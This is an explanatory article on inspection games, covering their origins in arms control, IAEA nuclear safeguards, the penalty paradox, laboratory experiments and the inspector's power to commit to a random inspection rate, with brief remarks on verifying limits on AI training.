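# Inspection games and the allocation of limited verification effort

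## What an inspection game is and where it came from

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which one party, the *inspector*, checks whether another, the *inspectee*, keeps to a rule. The inspectee may gain by breaking the rule and will try to hide any violation. The inspector has too few inspections to check everything. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists applications including arms control, tax auditing, fare evasion, pollution and homeland security, so the inspectee can be a state, a company or a bus passenger.

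An inspector cannot be everywhere at once, so it has to decide how often to inspect, which sites to visit, when to arrive and how many items to examine. The inspectee will take these choices into account when deciding whether and where to cheat.

### Tickets in Munich

In July 1997 a newspaper reported a complaint by Munich's city treasurer that fines covered only about half the cost of ticket inspectors on the city's public transport. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses this as an introductory case. With a single inspector for the whole network, many passengers would ride without paying, and the fines would easily cover the inspector's cost. If every passenger were checked, everyone would buy a ticket, and the city would have to pay for many inspectors who collected no fines. The right amount of checking lies between these extremes and depends on how passengers respond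 to it.

To turn this into a game, the analyst first gives each player a *payoff* for each outcome, a number that represents how much the player values it. Here the payoffs can be money. Suppose the fare is 3 euros, the fine is 60 and a check costs the transport company 1. A passenger who buys a ticket gets −3 whether or not an inspector comes by. One who rides free gets 0 if nobody checks and −60 if somebody does. The company gets 3 from a paying passenger it doesn't check, 2 from a paying passenger it checks, 59 from a fare dodger it catches and 0 from one it misses. Measured against compliance, the passenger's *gain* from an undetected violation, *g*, is the 3 euros saved, and the *penalty* for a detected one, *c*, is 57, the fine minus the unpaid fare.

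A *strategy* is a plan of action, and a *mixed strategy* is one that chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities, such as checking each bus with probability one in ten. Randomising helps because, if inspectors worked the same line every Tuesday, regular riders would learn to buy tickets only on Tuesdays. Avenhaus suspects that a similar problem contributed to Munich's trouble, since habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before checks began.

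An *equilibrium*, as the mathematician John Nash defined it, is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. "Nobody checks and everybody pays" is not an equilibrium, because a passenger who knows that nobody checks will stop paying. In the basic version of the game, the two players choose without knowing each other's choice. In another version, *inspector leadership*, the inspector first announces an inspection plan and cannot change it, and the inspectee then responds. Von Stengel shows that when inspections are spread over several periods, this power to commit raises the inspector's payoff.

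Inspections can also give wrong results. The *miss probability*, β, is the chance that an inspector who visits a site where a violation is under way finds nothing. The *false-alarm probability*, α, is the chance that a measurement at a compliant site indicates a violation. The inspectee is concerned with the overall *detection probability*, *D*, which accounts for the chance that the inspector goes to another site, examines the wrong items at the right site, or examines the right item and misses the violation.

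A transport company might prefer catching a fare dodger to carrying a paying passenger, since it collects 59 euros instead of 3. In Avenhaus's model of an arms control treaty, by contrast, the inspector's best outcome is that the state complies. A detected violation is a loss, and an undetected one is a larger loss. An inspector who uncovers a secret weapons programme has done the job well, but has failed to stop the state from starting one, which was the first purpose of inspection.

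Avenhaus reports that officials and political scientists have often objected to modelling inspections as a game because it treats a state that has ratified a treaty as a possible cheat. He answers that this assumption is unavoidable, because showing that compliance is an equilibrium requires working out what the state would get by violating the treaty. Doing this calculation does not accuse the state of cheating, and ideally it shows that the state would gain nothing by doing so.

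### The safeguards objective

The inspector in most of this theory is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), every member state other than the five recognised nuclear powers must let the agency verify that its civilian nuclear material stays civilian. The agency does this through a system of accounts, measurements and inspections called *safeguards*. The IAEA's model for agreements under the treaty, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), gives the objective of safeguards as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons or to unknown purposes, and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection".

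The same document makes material accountancy, which is bookkeeping backed by measurement, the fundamental method, with containment and surveillance to complement it. It also lists random sampling as a way to get the most from the agency's money, and it requires the agency to avoid unduly interfering in the running of plants. The agency's verification effort is therefore limited both by its budget and by the states' unwillingness to let it check everything.

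The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to build one nuclear explosive. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, it is an amount containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235, and for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, 75 kilograms of the isotope. These figures are larger than the critical mass, the minimum needed for a chain reaction, because they allow for material lost in manufacture.

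The significant quantity sets the size of the violation that inspectors must be able to detect. The IAEA (1983) notes that a fuel assembly in a typical research reactor holds no more than about 400 grams of highly enriched uranium, so a state would have to take more than sixty assemblies to get a significant quantity. It could take them all at once or a few at a time, and the agency plans for both.

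The glossary also puts numbers on "timely". Its *conversion times* estimate how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. They are 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. A finding is of little use after the bomb is finished, so inspection theorists speak of a *critical time*, the period within which the inspector must find a violation for the finding to count.

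An advisory group of safeguards experts proposed these numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines, and the agency conceded in its 1983 booklet that they "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms". Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, thinks the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too large. By the estimates Cochran uses, a technically advanced state could make a 20-kiloton weapon from 3 kilograms of plutonium and a one-kiloton weapon from 1 kilogram. If that is right, a state could divert enough for a bomb while staying well below the amount inspectors plan to detect. The glossary still gives 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 for highly enriched uranium. Lowering these quantities would mean more checking, and Cochran observes that tight resources and resistance from member countries already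 keep inspections less frequent than the agency's goals imply. The agency had 190 states to cover in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

The deterrence half of the objective is harder to measure. The agency's glossary calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" and adds only that it should rise with the ability to detect. Inspection theorists do quantify it, but they need extra inputs. According to *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), technical data such as miss probabilities and the number of inspections are enough if a violation is taken for granted and the aim is only to detect it as early as possible. Working out whether the inspectee will violate at all also requires "political parameters", meaning what the inspectee gains by getting away with a violation and loses by being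 caught. These gains and losses cannot be measured with an instrument. The 1983 booklet also notes that detection may do little to deter a state that expects no effective sanctions to follow.

### Faulty goods and hidden submarines

Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish inspection games from two related problems, the first of which is quality control. A factory that tests one light bulb in a hundred also samples because it cannot test everything, but no adversary is trying to keep the faulty bulbs out of the sample. A state that diverts nuclear material can act to avoid detection. The methods listed in the IAEA's glossary include substituting dummy fuel assemblies for real ones, borrowing material from another plant for the duration of an inspection, and falsifying records. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) starts from the problem that somebody may have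 tampered with the population from which the inspector draws a sample. An average defect rate is then a poor guide, and the inspector has to plan for the violation that would be hardest to find.

As in a statistical test, the inspector in an inspection game looks at data and decides between two hypotheses, compliance and violation. But in the framework of *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the inspectee can manipulate the data the inspector sees, which makes the problem a game as well as a test.

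The second relative of the inspection game is the search game, such as a destroyer hunting a submarine in wartime. The submarine hides strategically, but it breaks no rule by hiding and has no option to comply, so the destroyer's captain has nothing to deter. An inspector, by contrast, mainly hopes that the inspectee will choose to comply.

Whether a model counts as an inspection game depends more on the situation it describes than on its formulas. Engineers who schedule equipment checks sometimes assume that the equipment will fail at the worst possible moment, as if an adversary had chosen it. Avenhaus and Krieger found that one such model, from 1982, could serve as an inspection game. Similarly, models of customs officers trying to catch smugglers crossing a strait at night have the same mathematical form as some models of nuclear inspection.

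### From test bans to the wider treaties

Game theory was less than two decades old as a field when researchers began applying it to arms control. In the early 1960s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of inspection, and Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, wrote what Avenhaus and Krieger believe was the first genuine inspection game in the open literature. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the later work into three phases.

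The first period of research ran from about 1961 to 1968 and dealt with a ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers constantly pick up tremors that might be earthquakes or explosions, and under the proposed treaties an inspector could have visited the sites of only a few. Analysts in this period concentrated on the strategy of which events to inspect and when, and gave less attention to errors in the data.

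The second phase began with the NPT, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. By the end of 1982 it had 121 member states, and 39 of those without nuclear weapons had significant nuclear activities. The central problem was now material accountancy. At the end of each period, an inspector compares the amount of material recorded in a plant's books with the amount measured there. The two figures rarely agree exactly, because every measurement has some error. The inspector has to judge whether a gap is ordinary error or a sign of theft, knowing that a clever thief would keep the theft small enough to look like error. Theorists therefore had to build statistical decision theory into their games, and both sides had to take the harm from false alarms into account.

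A third phase began in 1985 and brought more ambitious agreements: the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the one on conventional forces in Europe and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The NPT system also seemed to have failed in Iraq and North Korea. Until then the IAEA had looked mainly at *declared sites*, which states report. The discovery of nuclear activity at *undeclared sites*, which a state keeps from the inspector, led the agency to start a strengthening programme in 1993 and to adopt an additional protocol in 1997 that widened its access to information and places. Much of the theory from the first two phases deals only with auditing a list of declared sites, not with finding out whether the list is complete.

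Researchers in the field openly acknowledge some doubt about how much their work has guided real inspectors. The NPT system has prompted many models, some of which give concrete advice. Avenhaus and Krieger write that, for other treaties, inspection games played over time have been used less than they deserve. They found no published real-world application of the smuggling models, though they suspect that some confidential ones exist.

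Artificial intelligence poses the same problem, but without one of the advantages that nuclear inspectors have. Suppose governments agree to prohibit some kinds of AI work, such as training models beyond a certain scale. The chips that could do the prohibited training also do permitted work, often in the same data center. Nuclear plants are dual-use as well, but the IAEA's 1983 booklet argued that safeguards could still work because nuclear material is easy to detect and measure accurately, and in the early years was scarce and confined to a few countries. If a plant diverts plutonium, some of its plutonium is missing, whereas a data center that has run a prohibited job still has all its chips. An inspector who counts them learns how much computing the site could have done, but not what it was for.

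## One inspector, one site: why both sides randomise

The smallest inspection game has one inspector, one site and one period. The inspectee either complies or violates, and the inspector either visits the site or stays away. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. Assume for now that a visit always uncovers any violation and never raises a false alarm.

The inspectee gets 0 for complying, *g* for an undetected violation and −*c* for a detected one. A visit costs the inspector *k*. An undetected violation costs it *L*. A detected violation costs it a smaller amount, *a*. With *g* = 10, *c* = 40, *k* = 1, *L* = 60 and *a* = 10, the payoffs are as follows, the inspectee's first:

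| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspectee complies** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Inspectee violates** | −40, −11 | 10, −60 |

The −11 is the 10 lost through the violation plus the 1 spent on the visit.

### Solving the game

Suppose the inspectee complies and the inspector stays away. The inspectee can then raise its payoff from 0 to 10 by violating. If it does, the inspector would rather visit and lose 11 than stay away and lose 60. Facing a certain visit, the inspectee goes back to complying. Visits now find nothing but still lower the inspector's payoff, so the inspector stops making them, and both players are back where they started. In every cell of the table one of them wants to switch, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, compare the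 situation to a penalty kick in football. The goalkeeper wants to dive to the side the kicker chooses and the kicker wants to shoot to the other side, so a player whose choice is predictable loses.

The cycle occurs only if detection leaves the inspectee worse off than compliance (*c* > 0) and a visit during a violation is worth its cost (*L* − *a* > *k*). If either condition fails, the inspectee simply violates.

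When both hold, the players have to randomise, and the probabilities follow from a short calculation. If the inspector visits with probability *p*, a violation brings the inspectee on average

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pc* = *g* − *p*(*g* + *c*).

Compliance brings 0. The two are equal when

*p* = *g*/(*g* + *c*) = 10/50 = 0.2.

The inspectee is willing to either violate or comply only when *p* = 0.2. At *p* = 0.19 a violation is worth 0.5 on average, so the inspectee would always violate, and the inspector would want to visit every time. At *p* = 0.21 a violation loses 0.5 on average, so the inspectee would always comply, and the inspector would want to stop visiting.

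Now let the inspectee violate with probability *q*. A visit costs the inspector *k* + *qa* on average, and staying away costs *qL*. These are equal when

*q* = *k*/(*L* − *a*) = 1/50 = 0.02.

In equilibrium, how often the inspector visits depends on what the inspectee could gain and lose, and how often the inspectee violates depends on the inspector's costs. The inspectee's expected payoff is 0, the same as if it always complied. The inspector expects to lose 1.2 per period, 0.2 from visits and 1.0 from violations.

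### The penalty paradox

If governments double the penalty from 40 to 80, the inspection probability falls to 10/90, or about 0.11. The violation probability stays at 0.02, because *c* does not appear in its formula. The inspector's expected loss also stays at 1.2. The inspector spends less on visits, but the chance of an undetected violation in a given period rises from 1.6% to about 1.8%.

In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) built a general argument about law enforcement on this result. He criticised the economic theory of crime, in which a would-be offender weighs the gain against the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. Tsebelis thinks this theory commits a "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" by treating a thinking opponent as part of nature. Someone without an umbrella can take the chance of rain as given because it does not depend on who goes outdoors,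 but the chance of meeting a patrol depends on how drivers behave, since police have more reason to patrol where drivers speed.

If the inspector kept visiting with probability 0.2, doubling the penalty would change the average value of a violation from 0 to −8, and violations would stop. Tsebelis accepts that something like this can happen in the short run. But the inspector then notices that it is finding no violations and cuts back, which makes violating attractive again. The inspection rate settles at a lower level, while the violation rate returns to its old one. Rewarding compliance also leaves the violation rate unchanged and lowers the inspection rate.

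On this view, governments that want fewer violations should change the enforcer's incentives. Halving the cost of a visit to 0.5 would halve *q* to 0.01. But if discovering a violation became more painful for the inspector, perhaps because it set off a diplomatic crisis, *a* would rise and violations would become more common, with *q* reaching 0.04 at *a* = 35.

Tsebelis cites, as indirect evidence, a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which concluded that research could not yet confirm that penalties deter crime. This is weak evidence, because failing to establish an effect does not show that there is none. Tsebelis also points out that legal systems may become stricter when crime rises, which could hide a real deterrent effect in the statistics.

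### Where the paradox breaks down

The result holds only when the penalty affects the inspectee's payoffs alone. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes a game in which the inspector keeps the fine, so the fine appears in both players' formulas. If detection is perfect and the inspector loses exactly what the violator gains from an undetected violation, the violation probability is *k*/(*g* + *c*).

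Munich's ticket inspectors are in this position. At the fare and costs used earlier, 1.7% of passengers ride free in equilibrium and the company checks 5% of all passengers. If the city doubles the 60-euro fine, both figures halve. A bigger fine makes each catch more profitable, so the company keeps checking even when fare dodgers are rare. An arms inspector collects no fines, but a penalty that forced the violator to undo some of the damage would lower *a* and therefore *q*.

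Tsebelis also applied the argument to economic sanctions, where one country acts and another then decides whether to punish it. The argument seems to fit this case poorly. If the second country can see a violation and prefers to punish it, the first will expect the punishment and has no reason to violate when the sanction outweighs the gain. The paradox depends on the enforcer having to decide before it knows whether there is a violation. Inspectors usually have to do this, but governments imposing sanctions often don't.

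A more basic objection is to the assumption that the inspector will relax as soon as violations fall. Under inspector leadership, the inspector commits to an inspection probability *p* in advance. By setting *p* slightly above 0.2, it could stop violations altogether and lose only about 0.2 per period instead of 1.2. A heavier penalty would then reduce this loss to about 0.11. Tsebelis argued that an enforcer that moves first would still end up at the old equilibrium, because police who find no speeding will want to patrol less. But his argument assumes that the police can cut patrols whenever they like, which means they have not committed to a patrol rate.

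The inspector may not need a formal commitment. In *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, Andreozzi (2010) models a single forward-looking inspector facing a population of would-be offenders who don't look ahead. This inspector gets the same payoff as one that can commit to an inspection probability. It recognises that skipping visits today leads to violations later, so it has a reason to keep visiting sites where it finds nothing. The IAEA has dealt with many of the same states for decades, and in this respect it is more like Andreozzi's inspector than one that stops visiting when it finds no violations.

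Real inspectees can also choose how serious a violation to commit. Tsebelis claimed that the paradox still holds when there are many possible crimes, relying on a theorem that any two-player game without an equilibrium in fixed choices has exactly one mixed equilibrium. The theorem is false. In one counterexample, two players each choose one of two tables and one side of a coin. If they choose different tables, both get nothing. If they choose the same table, one player gets 2 if the coins match and 1 if they don't, while the other gets 1 if they match and 2 if they don't. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, but the game has a mixed equilibrium at each table and a third in which the players also randomise between tables.

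Tsebelis allows that a player whose payoffs change may switch to different actions, which is an important exception. If the original example also includes a small violation with a gain of 2 and a penalty of 10, that violation breaks even at an inspection probability of 2/12, about 0.17. At the equilibrium rate of 0.2 its expected payoff is negative, so the inspectee mixes only between compliance and the large violation. Doubling the penalty for the large violation alone lowers its break-even point to 0.11. The inspector must still visit with probability 0.17 because of the small violation, and at that rate the inspectee would lose 5 on average by committing the large one. The heavier penalty therefore eliminates the large violation, but the inspectee sometimes commits the small one instead. If the inspector loses 12 from an undetected small violation and 2 from a detected one, the inspectee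 commits it with probability 0.1.

### Laboratory tests

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) reports a test of the paradox with 196 subjects at the University of Leipzig. Rauhut and Junker also report this test. The subjects first earned money in a knowledge quiz. The experimenters then assigned each subject the role of inspectee or inspector for 30 rounds. In every round, they randomly formed new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors. Each inspectee could steal from the other, gaining 5 points and costing the victim 10. Each inspector could pay 5 points to check one inspectee and earned 10 for catching a theft.

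The penalty was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. A thief who was caught kept the 5 stolen points, so the net loss, *c*, was 1 or 20. In equilibrium, inspectors should check 5/6 of the time (83%) under the low penalty and 5/25 of the time (20%) under the high one. Inspectees should steal half the time under both.

Half of the sessions started with the low penalty and half with the high one. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the round-by-round averages.

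| | Equilibrium | Observed, low penalty first | Observed, high penalty first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low penalty: theft** | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| **Low penalty: inspection** | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| **High penalty: theft** | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| **High penalty: inspection** | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The inspectors checked less under the high penalty, but the drop was much smaller than the equilibrium predicts. An early analysis by Rauhut (2006), in *Crime and Punishment*, put it at 15 percentage points rather than the predicted 63. Theft fell by 21 points, although the equilibrium predicts no change.

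The inspectors' slow adjustment largely explains why theft fell. Under the low penalty they checked about 55% of the time, so a theft earned 1.7 points on average. Under the high penalty they checked 40% of the time, and a theft lost 5 points on average. Thieves did steal less under the high penalty, but a perfectly calculating thief would have stolen every time under the low penalty and never under the high one.

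Rauhut and Junker then simulated the game with artificial players. When the players calculated without error, theft and inspection rates fluctuated but averaged out to the equilibrium. When each decision was about half calculation and half random noise, the results resembled those of the human subjects. Noise that affected only the players' estimates of each other's behaviour did not reproduce the pattern. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are imperfectly rational.

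That may be too strong. Rauhut found that subjects learned slowly, and they had only 15 rounds at each penalty. The inspectors also had less reason to concentrate, because a point was worth 2 cents to them and 10 cents to an inspectee. More rounds and higher pay for inspectors might have brought behaviour closer to the equilibrium. It isn't obvious whether real inspectorates would come closer to it than the subjects did. Inspectorates have analysts and long experience, but one that is slow to revise its inspection plans would behave much like the students who kept checking too often under the high penalty, and would get the same extra deterrence.

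In *Encouraging Compliance*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) compared fines for people who break a standard with bonuses for people who meet it. They predicted from theory that fines would reduce violations and bonuses would increase them. Both predictions follow from the formula for *q* if the money passes between the two players. A fine paid to the inspector makes a catch more valuable, while a bonus paid by the inspector to people it finds complying raises the cost of a visit, as if *k* had gone up. In the experiment, fines did reduce violations. If the inspector collects the fines, that result fits the theory and does not contradict the paradox.

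For the paradox to work, an inspectee who sees a heavier penalty has to expect fewer inspections. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, tested this with 675 people, who each played an online game once in a group of three. One player could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross. That player knew the sanction, which ranged from 100 to 1,900 points, but not the detection probability. An enforcer had set that probability between 25% and 85%, at a cost that rose with it. In some groups a player had chosen the sanction, and in others a computer had drawn it at random.

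A taker interested only in money breaks even when the detection probability is 1,500/(1,500 + sanction). That is 94% at the lowest sanction, which is higher than the enforcer could choose, and 44% at the highest. An enforcer who wanted to protect the donation could therefore choose a somewhat lower detection probability as sanctions rose from the middle of the range. Enforcers instead chose higher probabilities at higher sanctions when a player had chosen the sanction, and their choices did not vary with its size when the computer had drawn it. The potential takers' guesses about detection hardly changed with the sanction in any group.

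So these subjects did not expect a heavier penalty to come with less enforcement, and people with such beliefs have no reason to discount the penalty. But the design differs from the two-by-two game in important ways. The enforcer saw the sanction before choosing, and detection saved money for a charity, not for the enforcer, whose cheapest choice was always the lowest probability. Enforcers who paid for a higher probability were presumably acting on some sense of duty. There was also only one round, so nobody could learn from experience.

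None of this tests the theory at the violation rates that matter for arms control. With the Leipzig payoffs, the equilibrium theft rate is 50%. At a rate of 2%, an inspector would have to wait many rounds to see one violation, and so could hardly adjust to changes in the rate.

### What randomising means for a single state

An agency can easily put the inspector's side of the equilibrium into practice by drawing lots each month to decide whether to visit a site. The inspectee's side is harder to interpret, because few people imagine a head of government choosing at random whether to build a bomb. The state also has no reason to prefer violating with probability 0.02 over 0.01 or 0.5, since in equilibrium it does equally well by violating and by complying. The 0.02 figure depends only on the inspector's payoffs.

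For fare dodgers, *q* can be the proportion of passengers who ride without a ticket. If it is 2%, no individual passenger needs to randomise. Kolokoltsov and colleagues treat the violation probability this way, as the share of violators in a large population whose members copy whatever seems to be working for others. This interpretation fits states badly. Among 190 states, 2% would be about four, but states differ greatly in what they would gain from a weapon and in how much they fear the penalty, so an average over all of them is a poor guide to any one.

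A more convincing interpretation goes back to the game theorist John Harsanyi, whose 1973 result Tsebelis uses. Suppose the state knows exactly what it would gain from a violation, while the inspector knows only that the gain is equally likely to be anywhere between 9 and 11. If the inspector visits with probability 0.215, the state violates if its gain is above 10.96 and complies if it is below, so it never needs to randomise. Since 2% of the possible gains are above 10.96, the inspector still faces a violation probability of 0.02. As the range of possible gains shrinks towards 10, the inspection probability approaches the original 0.2.

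On this account, *q* describes the inspector's uncertainty about a state that has already decided whether to violate. The account doesn't require a long series of choices, so it works equally well for a state that will violate once or never. It also removes the puzzle about indifference, since almost every possible type of state now strictly prefers one action to the other. The penalty paradox remains, because with *c* at 80 the inspector can reduce the probability of a visit to about 0.12 and the same 2% of possible states still violate.

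Such a figure is hard to check by observation. A state that violated with probability 0.02 each year, independently of its past behaviour, would still have an 82% chance of a clean record after ten years and a 50% chance after thirty-four. An inspector therefore can't tell from decades of compliance whether a state has no wish to cheat or has not yet had enough to gain from it.

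## How often to inspect so that cheating does not pay

In the one-site game with *g* = 10, *c* = 40, *k* = 1, *L* = 60 and *a* = 10, the inspector loses an average of 1.2 per period when both players choose at the same time, but only about 0.2 if it commits in advance to an inspection rate slightly above 0.2.

### Announcing the rate

Maschler (1966) introduced inspector leadership in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*. The inspectee has promised to perform a duty, and the inspector may occasionally check that it has. Maschler assumed that the inspector can announce its mixed strategy if it wishes, while the inspectee, having given its promise, cannot openly threaten to break it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, a name that von Stengel traces to an economist who took a model of firms choosing their output simultaneously and let one of them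 move first.

Only the inspector can lead, which matters because the inspectee would also gain from going first. Suppose a state could bind itself to violate with a probability just under 0.02. The inspector would then do better on average by staying away. The state would gain almost 0.2 per period on average, and the inspector would still lose almost 1.2. But a state that announced this plan would be publicly admitting that it meant to break the treaty. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, also think it reasonable in arms control to let only the inspector announce a strategy.

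With perfect detection, a violation brings the inspectee 10 − 50*p* on average when the inspector has announced the rate *p*. The inspectee violates if this is positive and complies if it is negative:

| Announced rate | Inspectee's best response | Inspector's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Violate | −60 |
| 0.10 | Violate | −55.1 |
| 0.19 | Violate | −50.7 |
| 0.21 | Comply | −0.21 |
| 0.50 | Comply | −0.50 |
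| 1 | Comply | −1 |

At an inspection rate of exactly 0.2, the inspectee does equally well by cheating or complying. Maschler assumed that it would then comply, as the inspector prefers. Von Stengel justifies this assumption by noting that the inspector could otherwise get compliance by announcing a very slightly higher rate.

A real inspector would want a wider margin than that, since it can only estimate *g* and *c*. In the table, raising the inspection rate from 0.21 to 0.50 increases the inspector's loss by 0.29 per period, while lowering it from 0.21 to 0.19 increases the loss by about 50, so the inspector should probably err on the high side. If it thinks *g* could be as high as 20 and *c* as low as 20, it needs a rate of 0.5 to be safe. At that rate, it still loses less than half of what it loses without commitment.

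Even committing to visit every period leaves the inspector better off than the equilibrium without commitment, provided that visits never miss a violation and the inspector has enough staff to make them. Constant visits cost *k*, while the equilibrium loss is *kL*/(*L* − *a*), which is larger whenever the inspector loses anything from a detected violation. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved more generally that a player who can commit to a mixed strategy gets at least as much as in the equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

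The inspector can announce how often it will inspect without helping a potential cheat, because it reveals only the probability and not which periods the draw has picked. From a rate of 0.21, the inspectee learns only that cheating isn't worthwhile.

### Inspections that can miss

With a miss probability of β, the overall detection probability is *D* = *p*(1 − β), since the inspector has to come and also has to find the violation. *D* then replaces *p* in the inspectee's calculation, so violation doesn't pay when

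*p*(1 − β) ≥ *g*/(*g* + *c*).

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold. In the example it is 0.2, and the inspector has to visit at a rate of at least 0.2/(1 − β):

| Miss probability β | Lowest rate that deters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | None |

An inspector that visits every period can deter cheating only if its miss probability β is at most *c*/(*g* + *c*), which is 0.8 here. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) derives a deterrence condition that reduces to the same limit when there are no false alarms. At β = 0.9, the inspectee violates whatever the inspector announces. Visiting is still worthwhile because it lowers the inspector's expected loss from 60 to 56. To restore deterrence at this miss probability, governments would have to raise the penalty from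 40 to at least 90.

Visiting several times in each period can make up for poor inspections if each visit's chance of missing a violation is independent of the others. Three such visits with β = 0.9 all miss with probability 0.73, so the detection probability is 0.27, which is enough to deter cheating. More visits do not help if the inspection method cannot detect this kind of violation. For example, an inspector who only counts a data center's chips cannot detect a prohibited training job, so β is 1 however often the inspector visits.

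Most real methods lie between these cases. Suppose there is an 85% chance that the inspectee has found a way of hiding that completely defeats the inspector's instruments, and a 15% chance that it hasn't and that one visit would expose the cheating. *D* then cannot exceed 0.15 however often the inspector comes, so the money for more visits would be better spent on a new instrument.

If each visit costs *k* and misses a violation with probability β, inspecting at the lowest rate that deters cheating costs *k*/(1 − β) times the deterrence threshold per period. With a threshold of 0.2, visits that cost 1 each and miss half of all violations therefore cost 0.4 per period. Visits that never miss would cost less per period at any price below 2 each. Inexpensive visits can compare well on this measure and still fail to deter. At a cost of 0.05 and β = 0.9, *k*/(1 − β) is only 0.5, but an inspector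 limited to one visit per period would detect a violation with probability at most 0.1, which is below the threshold.

The β in the condition has to be the miss probability for the violation most likely to escape detection. An average over all possible violations would be too optimistic. In Avenhaus and Okada's model, the inspector announces its whole test procedure, including which measurements will raise an alarm. The inspectee then decides whether to violate and, if so, how to spread the diversion over the stages of the game. It will choose the pattern most likely to escape the test, so the inspector should choose the test that makes this highest chance of escape as small as possible.

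Many inspection models assume a violation and look only for the plan most likely to detect it. In *Inspector Leadership*, Avenhaus and Canty (1996) ask whether such models have much relevance, since inspectees almost always comply. They argue that leadership justifies the results, because the plan that gives a violator the smallest chance of escape also deters best. The inspector can work out this plan without knowing *g* or *c*, and needs those numbers only to judge whether its detection probability is high enough. In Avenhaus and Okada's version, finding the plan without those numbers depends on the assumption that the gain and the penalty are the same however the inspectee commits the violation and whenever the inspector finds it.

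### Can the inspector keep its word?

The whole improvement from 1.2 to 0.2 depends on the inspector's commitment. Once the inspectee complies, an inspector that secretly stopped visiting would save about 0.2 per period until someone noticed. Von Stengel concedes that the inspector needs real power to commit, since it would otherwise respond to compliance by not inspecting.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell from visits alone that an inspector is visiting less often than it promised. Suppose an inspector has promised to visit each month with probability 0.25. If it keeps that promise, it will make three visits a year on average, but in about 16% of years it will make one or none. A year with a single visit is therefore weak evidence that the inspector has broken its promise.

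Von Stengel imagines a "roulette wheel" that decides in each period, with a probability that others can verify, whether to inspect. Simple cryptography can let the inspectee check the draw without learning the result in advance. Each month the inspector picks a secret number from 0 to 3 and publishes it in encrypted form, so that the number can't be changed later. The inspectee then openly names a number from 0 to 3. The inspector adds the two and visits if the sum is 0 or 4. Neither side can influence the result alone, and the inspectee doesn't know it until the inspector arrives. At the end of the year the inspector reveals its numbers, and anyone can check whether it made every visit the draw required.

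A treaty can also set the frequency of inspections instead of leaving it to the inspector. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) models an inspector who carries out an agreed, fixed number of inspections in each reference period. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead specify an overall frequency and a public random draw. If the quota is only a maximum, it protects the inspectee from intrusion but leaves the inspector free not to inspect. With a fixed number of visits, an inspectee who can count them can safely violate once the inspector has used them up.

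A standing agency has a further reason to keep its word, because it will need the inspectee to believe it again next year. Andreozzi's result about long-run inspectors depends on this. In the example, skipping a visit that the draw required saves the inspector 1. If the inspectee finds out and stops believing the announcements, the inspector returns to the game without commitment and loses 1.0 more in every later period. When skipped visits are always discovered, the inspector does better by making the required visits as long as it gives a loss in the next period more than half the weight of a loss now. When only one in ten is discovered, the weight has to be above 0.91. If the periods are months, an agency that plans years ahead can meet even this higher threshold without much difficulty.

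The objection still partly holds because governments fund the agency. The agency itself may have little temptation to skip visits, since it has already hired the inspectors and would save only the travel costs. But after many years of clean reports, governments may wonder why they are paying for so many visits. Cochran complains that limited resources and resistance from member countries keep IAEA inspections below the agency's own goals, which suggests that this pressure is real. A public draw would expose an agency that skipped visits, but it could not stop governments from agreeing to a lower inspection rate.

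Publishing the inspection criteria helps the inspector commit to them, to some extent. According to Avenhaus and Okada, various international safeguards systems already follow the leadership principle, in which the inspector notifies the inspectee of its procedures. If the criteria are public, any cut in the inspection rate is public too, and the agency or the governments behind it have to defend it. This makes a cut harder but still possible, so the strength of the commitment depends on the consequences of backing out, whereas the model treats commitment as absolute.

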